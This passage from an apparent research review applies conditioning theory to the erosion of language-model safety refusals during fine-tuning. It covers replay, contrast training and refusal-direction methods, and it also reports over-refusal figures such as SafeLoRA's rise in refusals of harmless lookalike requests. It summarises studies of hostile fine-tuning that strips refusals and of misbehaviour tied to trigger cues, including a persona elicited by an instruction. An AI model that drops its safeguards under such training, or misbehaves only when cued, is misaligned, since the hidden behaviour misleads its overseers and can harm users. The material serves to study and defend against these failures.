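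Customers rarely have the developer's original safety data, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model write its own safety-related requests and answer them. A second model flagged the unsafe answers, which they revised into safe ones. This material made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for five benign tasks. This replay lowered the average rate of harmful replies from 6.3% to 0.6% in Llama 3, from 16.4% to 10.7% in Qwen2.5, and from 45.5% to 13.7% in Mistral. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's score on a test of pronouns fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

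When Fang and colleagues replayed Llama's own answers unedited, the rate was still 5.9%, and when they left out the unsafe answers it was 5.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the new safety training in the revised answers rather than from preserving what the model already did. The rule predicts that examples the model already gets right teach it nothing at first, but they should have prevented more drift than they did.

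The results for different amounts of replay also contradict the rule, under which more replay should never hurt. After Llama was fine-tuned on school maths problems, 0.9% of its replies on one test were harmful with 10% replay, but 8.1% were harmful with 30%. Fang and colleagues suspect that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. Alternatively, the revised answers may have run out, leaving a smaller proportion of them in the larger amount of replay. They came from less than a tenth of the generated material, and Fang and colleagues used them for half of the replay only when there were enough.

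Replaying poor data can be worse than replaying nothing. Adding BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama's average rate of harmful replies to 31.6%. *DataRx* (2026) also found that safety got worse as the share of BeaverTails grew. With another dataset, Aegis, a few examples helped considerably, but adding more sometimes increased harmful compliance, possibly because the examples covered too narrow a range of risks. The rule can explain the worst cases if the supposedly safe replies partly comply with harmful requests, because replaying them is then a form of hostile fine-tuning.

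Varying the share of replay during training may work better than keeping it fixed. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) learns a replay schedule on a small model and applies it to a larger one. It reports more refusals of harmful requests and less forgetting than earlier replay methods.

### Contrast and context

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, training a model to answer lookalikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, shifts refusal strength from the features both share to those found only in harmful requests. In a trial on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado increased the lookalikes from 150 to 250 of the 500 safety examples. In one task order, refusals of lookalikes fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In another, refusals of lookalikes fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, and compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.7% to 7.9%.

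The drop in over-refusal fits the rule. Harmful compliance may have risen partly because the model was trained on 100 fewer refusals. The trial doesn't show whether contrast makes refusals last, since replay continued until the final test. To find out, someone would have to stop the replay, continue the benign training and test again.

Varying the context should help in a similar way. If safety training uses ten chat formats equally often instead of one, the harmful content ends up with a strength of 0.91 instead of 0.5, and each format has only 0.09. The model refuses with strength 0.91 in a format it has never seen, and benign fine-tuning in one of the ten formats can lower the strength of refusal there by at most 0.09. Any feature the ten formats share would reduce this benefit.

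The closest evidence concerns bad behaviour that became tied to a context. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when a prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

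This is an example of contrast affecting an unwanted behaviour. The model learned from the ordinary conversations not to misbehave in general, so the misbehaviour remained attached to cues from coding. Refusals that a model learns in one format could become confined to that format in the same way, and a test in that format would not reveal this limit.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried tying a bad behaviour to a cue that they could later remove. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, always with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler when the instruction was removed, but they nearly always did when it was present. Models trained without the instruction gave the name 31% of the time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led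 the models to give the name at a substantial rate, so the wording seems to have mattered more than the meaning.

In conditioning terms, the instruction overshadowed the other cues. A developer might protect a model's refusals by adding a distinctive prompt to a customer's training data and removing the prompt after training. However, the model could lose some of the new skill when the prompt is removed, and similar wording in a later request might weaken its refusals again.

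### Starting early

Under the delta rule, starting safety training early does not by itself make it last longer, because later training can overwrite old weights as easily as new ones. If starting early helps, it probably does so by changing the network's features. For example, it might make harmfulness a more salient cue, so that the model learns to associate refusal with harmfulness instead of the chat format.

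Sam and colleagues, whose models held up best after maths training when safety material was introduced early, found some evidence of this. The earlier the material appeared in pretraining, the more easily a simple classifier could separate harmful from safe text using the model's internal activity. The separation was clearest when a special tag marked harmful passages from the start. The tags also let a search procedure discard draft replies that seemed likely to lead to the tag, which worked best in the models that had seen the tags longest. But clearer separation did not always mean safer behaviour, since models introduced to safety material later were safer under ordinary sampling straight after pretraining.

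Models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe at that point. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that filtering for safe text alone increased harmful compliance after benign fine-tuning, while adding rephrased unsafe text reduced it. The rule predicts this, because a cue that never appears cannot gain strength. Sam and colleagues found no clear loss of general ability. Across seven tests, the models given safety material from the start averaged 37.2%, compared with 36.1% for those trained only on safe text.

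The biological argument for early training is weaker for networks. The animal trainer speculates that young mammals learn easily because evolution has made their brains most adaptable while they depend on their parents. A network has no similar early period unless its developers lower the learning rate during training.

### Refreshers

In the insurance example, the rule predicts that each refresher on harmful requests halves the loss of refusal in the next round of benign fine-tuning. The first round lowers refusal to 0.505. A refresher brings it back to 1 by adding equal amounts to the associative strengths of the chat format and the harmful content, which raises the strength of the harmful content to about 0.75. Another round of 100 new benign requests then lowers refusal only to 0.75, and after a second refresher, a third round lowers it only to 0.87.

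Guo and colleagues quickly restored refusals with a refresher of ten safety examples, but testing this prediction would require several rounds of loss and repair. A refresher's content may matter more than its timing, because it can miss damage tied to another context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with the Python prompt the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. This remaining problem was small and concerned general misbehaviour rather than refusals, but it suggests that refreshers should include the customer's format as well as the developer's.

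For models that learn from their users, the animal trainer proposes making each weight the sum of a fixed part, a part that learns quickly and soon decays, and a part that learns and decays slowly. The fixed part would hold the original safety training, so the model would drift back towards that training whenever users stopped pushing it away. Hinton and Plaut's network similarly combined fast and slow weights.

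### Keeping updates away from refusals

Other measures come from the geometry of networks instead of conditioning. LoRA and ASAM lost much of their benefit in Guo and colleagues' experiments as fine-tuning continued. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to control the direction of the changes that training makes:

1. Before fine-tuning, they find a few directions in the safe model's internal activity that are involved in refusing.
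2. They freeze all the model's weights and add small trainable modules that edit its internal activity at chosen layers.
3. They measure how much of each edit lies along the refusal directions.
4. They add a penalty for that part to the ordinary training loss, leaving the modules free to learn the task in other directions.

Under the delta rule, an update at right angles to the vector representing a harmful request cannot change the response to that request. RefusalGuard is designed to achieve the same effect inside a deep network. The table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA in Llama-3.1-8B after benign fine-tuning. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests.

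| Fine-tuning data | LoRA: harmful compliance | RefusalGuard: harmful compliance | LoRA: task accuracy | RefusalGuard: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the LoRA model answered 69% to 75% of harmful requests and the RefusalGuard model answered 2% or fewer. The loss in performance was larger here, with accuracy on maths problems at 67% instead of 76%. An attacker could leave out the penalty, so the method protects customers from accidents more than the public from attackers.

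LoRA changes the weights and RefusalGuard doesn't, so it is fairer to compare RefusalGuard with and without its penalty. Without the penalty, harmful compliance reached 41%. A moderate penalty cut this to 12% and lowered the usefulness score only from 0.781 to 0.772. The strongest penalty cut harmful compliance to 7%, its level before fine-tuning, and lowered the usefulness score to 0.749.

Asif and Amiri also tracked harmful compliance during training. Without the penalty, it rose from 7% to 11% by checkpoint 100, 23% by checkpoint 400 and 41% by checkpoint 1,000. The rise was fairly steady, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that the damage slows down, and Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law predicts that it speeds up. Either pattern could be hidden if requests differ in how much damage it takes before the model complies.

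The delta rule suggests a drawback that these tests would not have detected. If training cannot change the weight on the chat format in the insurance example, the model has to learn to answer each benign request through that request's own feature. Refusal of harmful requests stays at 1, but the model still half-refuses every new benign request. Asif and Amiri measured task accuracy and harmful compliance, but not refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

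Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest that preserving a model's refusal directions is not enough to keep it safe, and may not be necessary. In Mistral, distillation kept the main refusal direction almost unchanged (0.976 similarity to the original), yet the model still answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Supervised replay reduced the similarity to 0.718, and the model answered only 1.0%. Preserving the direction seems to preserve whatever the model did before, which is useful only if the model was already safe. A model can also refuse without its main refusal direction. When the researchers removed that direction from Llama, refusals fell by 71% after distillation but by only 6% after supervised replay.

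SafeLoRA, another method tested, corrects weight changes after fine-tuning by projecting some of them onto directions associated with the model's original safety training. It lowered Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised its refusals of harmless requests that resemble them from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting, it did not help Mistral.

### Rewarding good behaviour

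*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether reinforcement learning can make good behaviour last. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Graders rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The comparison model had the same amount of training, all on the usual data.

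The 5% dose improved scores on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and helpfulness, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Rewarding only general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gains. General ability did not decline, but refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the behaviour survived later training by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

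| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait training did little to protect the behaviour under direct attack, but it greatly limited how far the damage spread to other subjects. The rule could explain this if practice in many fields had linked good behaviour to features outside medicine, because training on bad medical advice would not weaken those links. But a version trained only on health conversations also improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, so the training can have broad effects without covering many fields. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not report whether that version resisted bad medical advice equally well.

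They acknowledge that the comparison is also flawed because the other model had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The extra resistance might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from rewarding these traits. Fine-tuning the comparison model from the first experiment in the same way would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A test plan

One experiment could test most of the rule's predictions about refusals:

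1. **Make several versions of one pretrained model.** Train one on harmful requests with refusals. Train a second on the same examples for ten times as many passes, a third with answered lookalikes added, and a fourth with the refusals spread over ten chat formats. Train a control on ordinary instructions, with no refusals.
2. **Fine-tune copies of each version.** Use benign data for some and hostile data for others, with at least five random seeds. Keep the learning rate low enough to preserve general ability.
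3. **Test at many points.** Save the model after 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 updates. At each point, test harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. Record the logit of a refusal as well as the harmful-compliance rate, because the logit can reveal changes that a threshold hides.
4. **Vary the context.** Repeat each test in the safety-training format, the customer's format and a format that neither used.
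5. **Add a little unrelated training.** Once hostile fine-tuning has stopped the refusals, train the model on 100 maths problems in the ordinary chat format and test it again.
6. **Measure relearning.** Teach the model to refuse half of the harmful topics, and count the examples it needs before it refuses each half reliably. Give the control the same training.

| Test | Result that favours the delta rule | Result that counts against it |
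|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many passes | Refusals last about as long, or modestly longer because of cross-entropy | Refusals last many times longer, or disappear sooner |
| Course of benign fine-tuning | The logit falls fastest at first | The logit barely moves at first, then falls faster and faster |
| Change of format | The loss is greatest in the customer's format | The loss is unrelated to the features that the formats share |
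| Unrelated training after hostile training | Refusals stay lost in the version trained only on harmful requests | Many of those refusals return |
| Relearning | The model and a matched control learn at the same speed | The model relearns much faster than the control |

The fourth test must use the version trained only on harmful requests. In the version trained with lookalikes, hostile fine-tuning can push the weight on the chat format below zero. Unrelated training would then raise that weight again, so the rule itself predicts that some refusal returns.

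The relearning test would be the most informative, but the control must match the other model on more than average refusal rate, because the savings Hinton and Plaut found can occur even under the delta rule. The control should start with the same refusal logit as the other model on each request, or at least on each topic, and have similar general ability. If the two models also had the same fixed features, the delta rule would give them identical learning curves.

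A company with a single customer model could run a smaller version of this trial. It would save the model at several points while training it on the insurance summaries, then test refusals in both the customer's format and the original one. If refusals had weakened, it could retrain a copy on ten safety examples, check that the copy still answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and fine-tune it on a fresh batch of summaries. The rule predicts that the second batch would do about half as much damage as the first.
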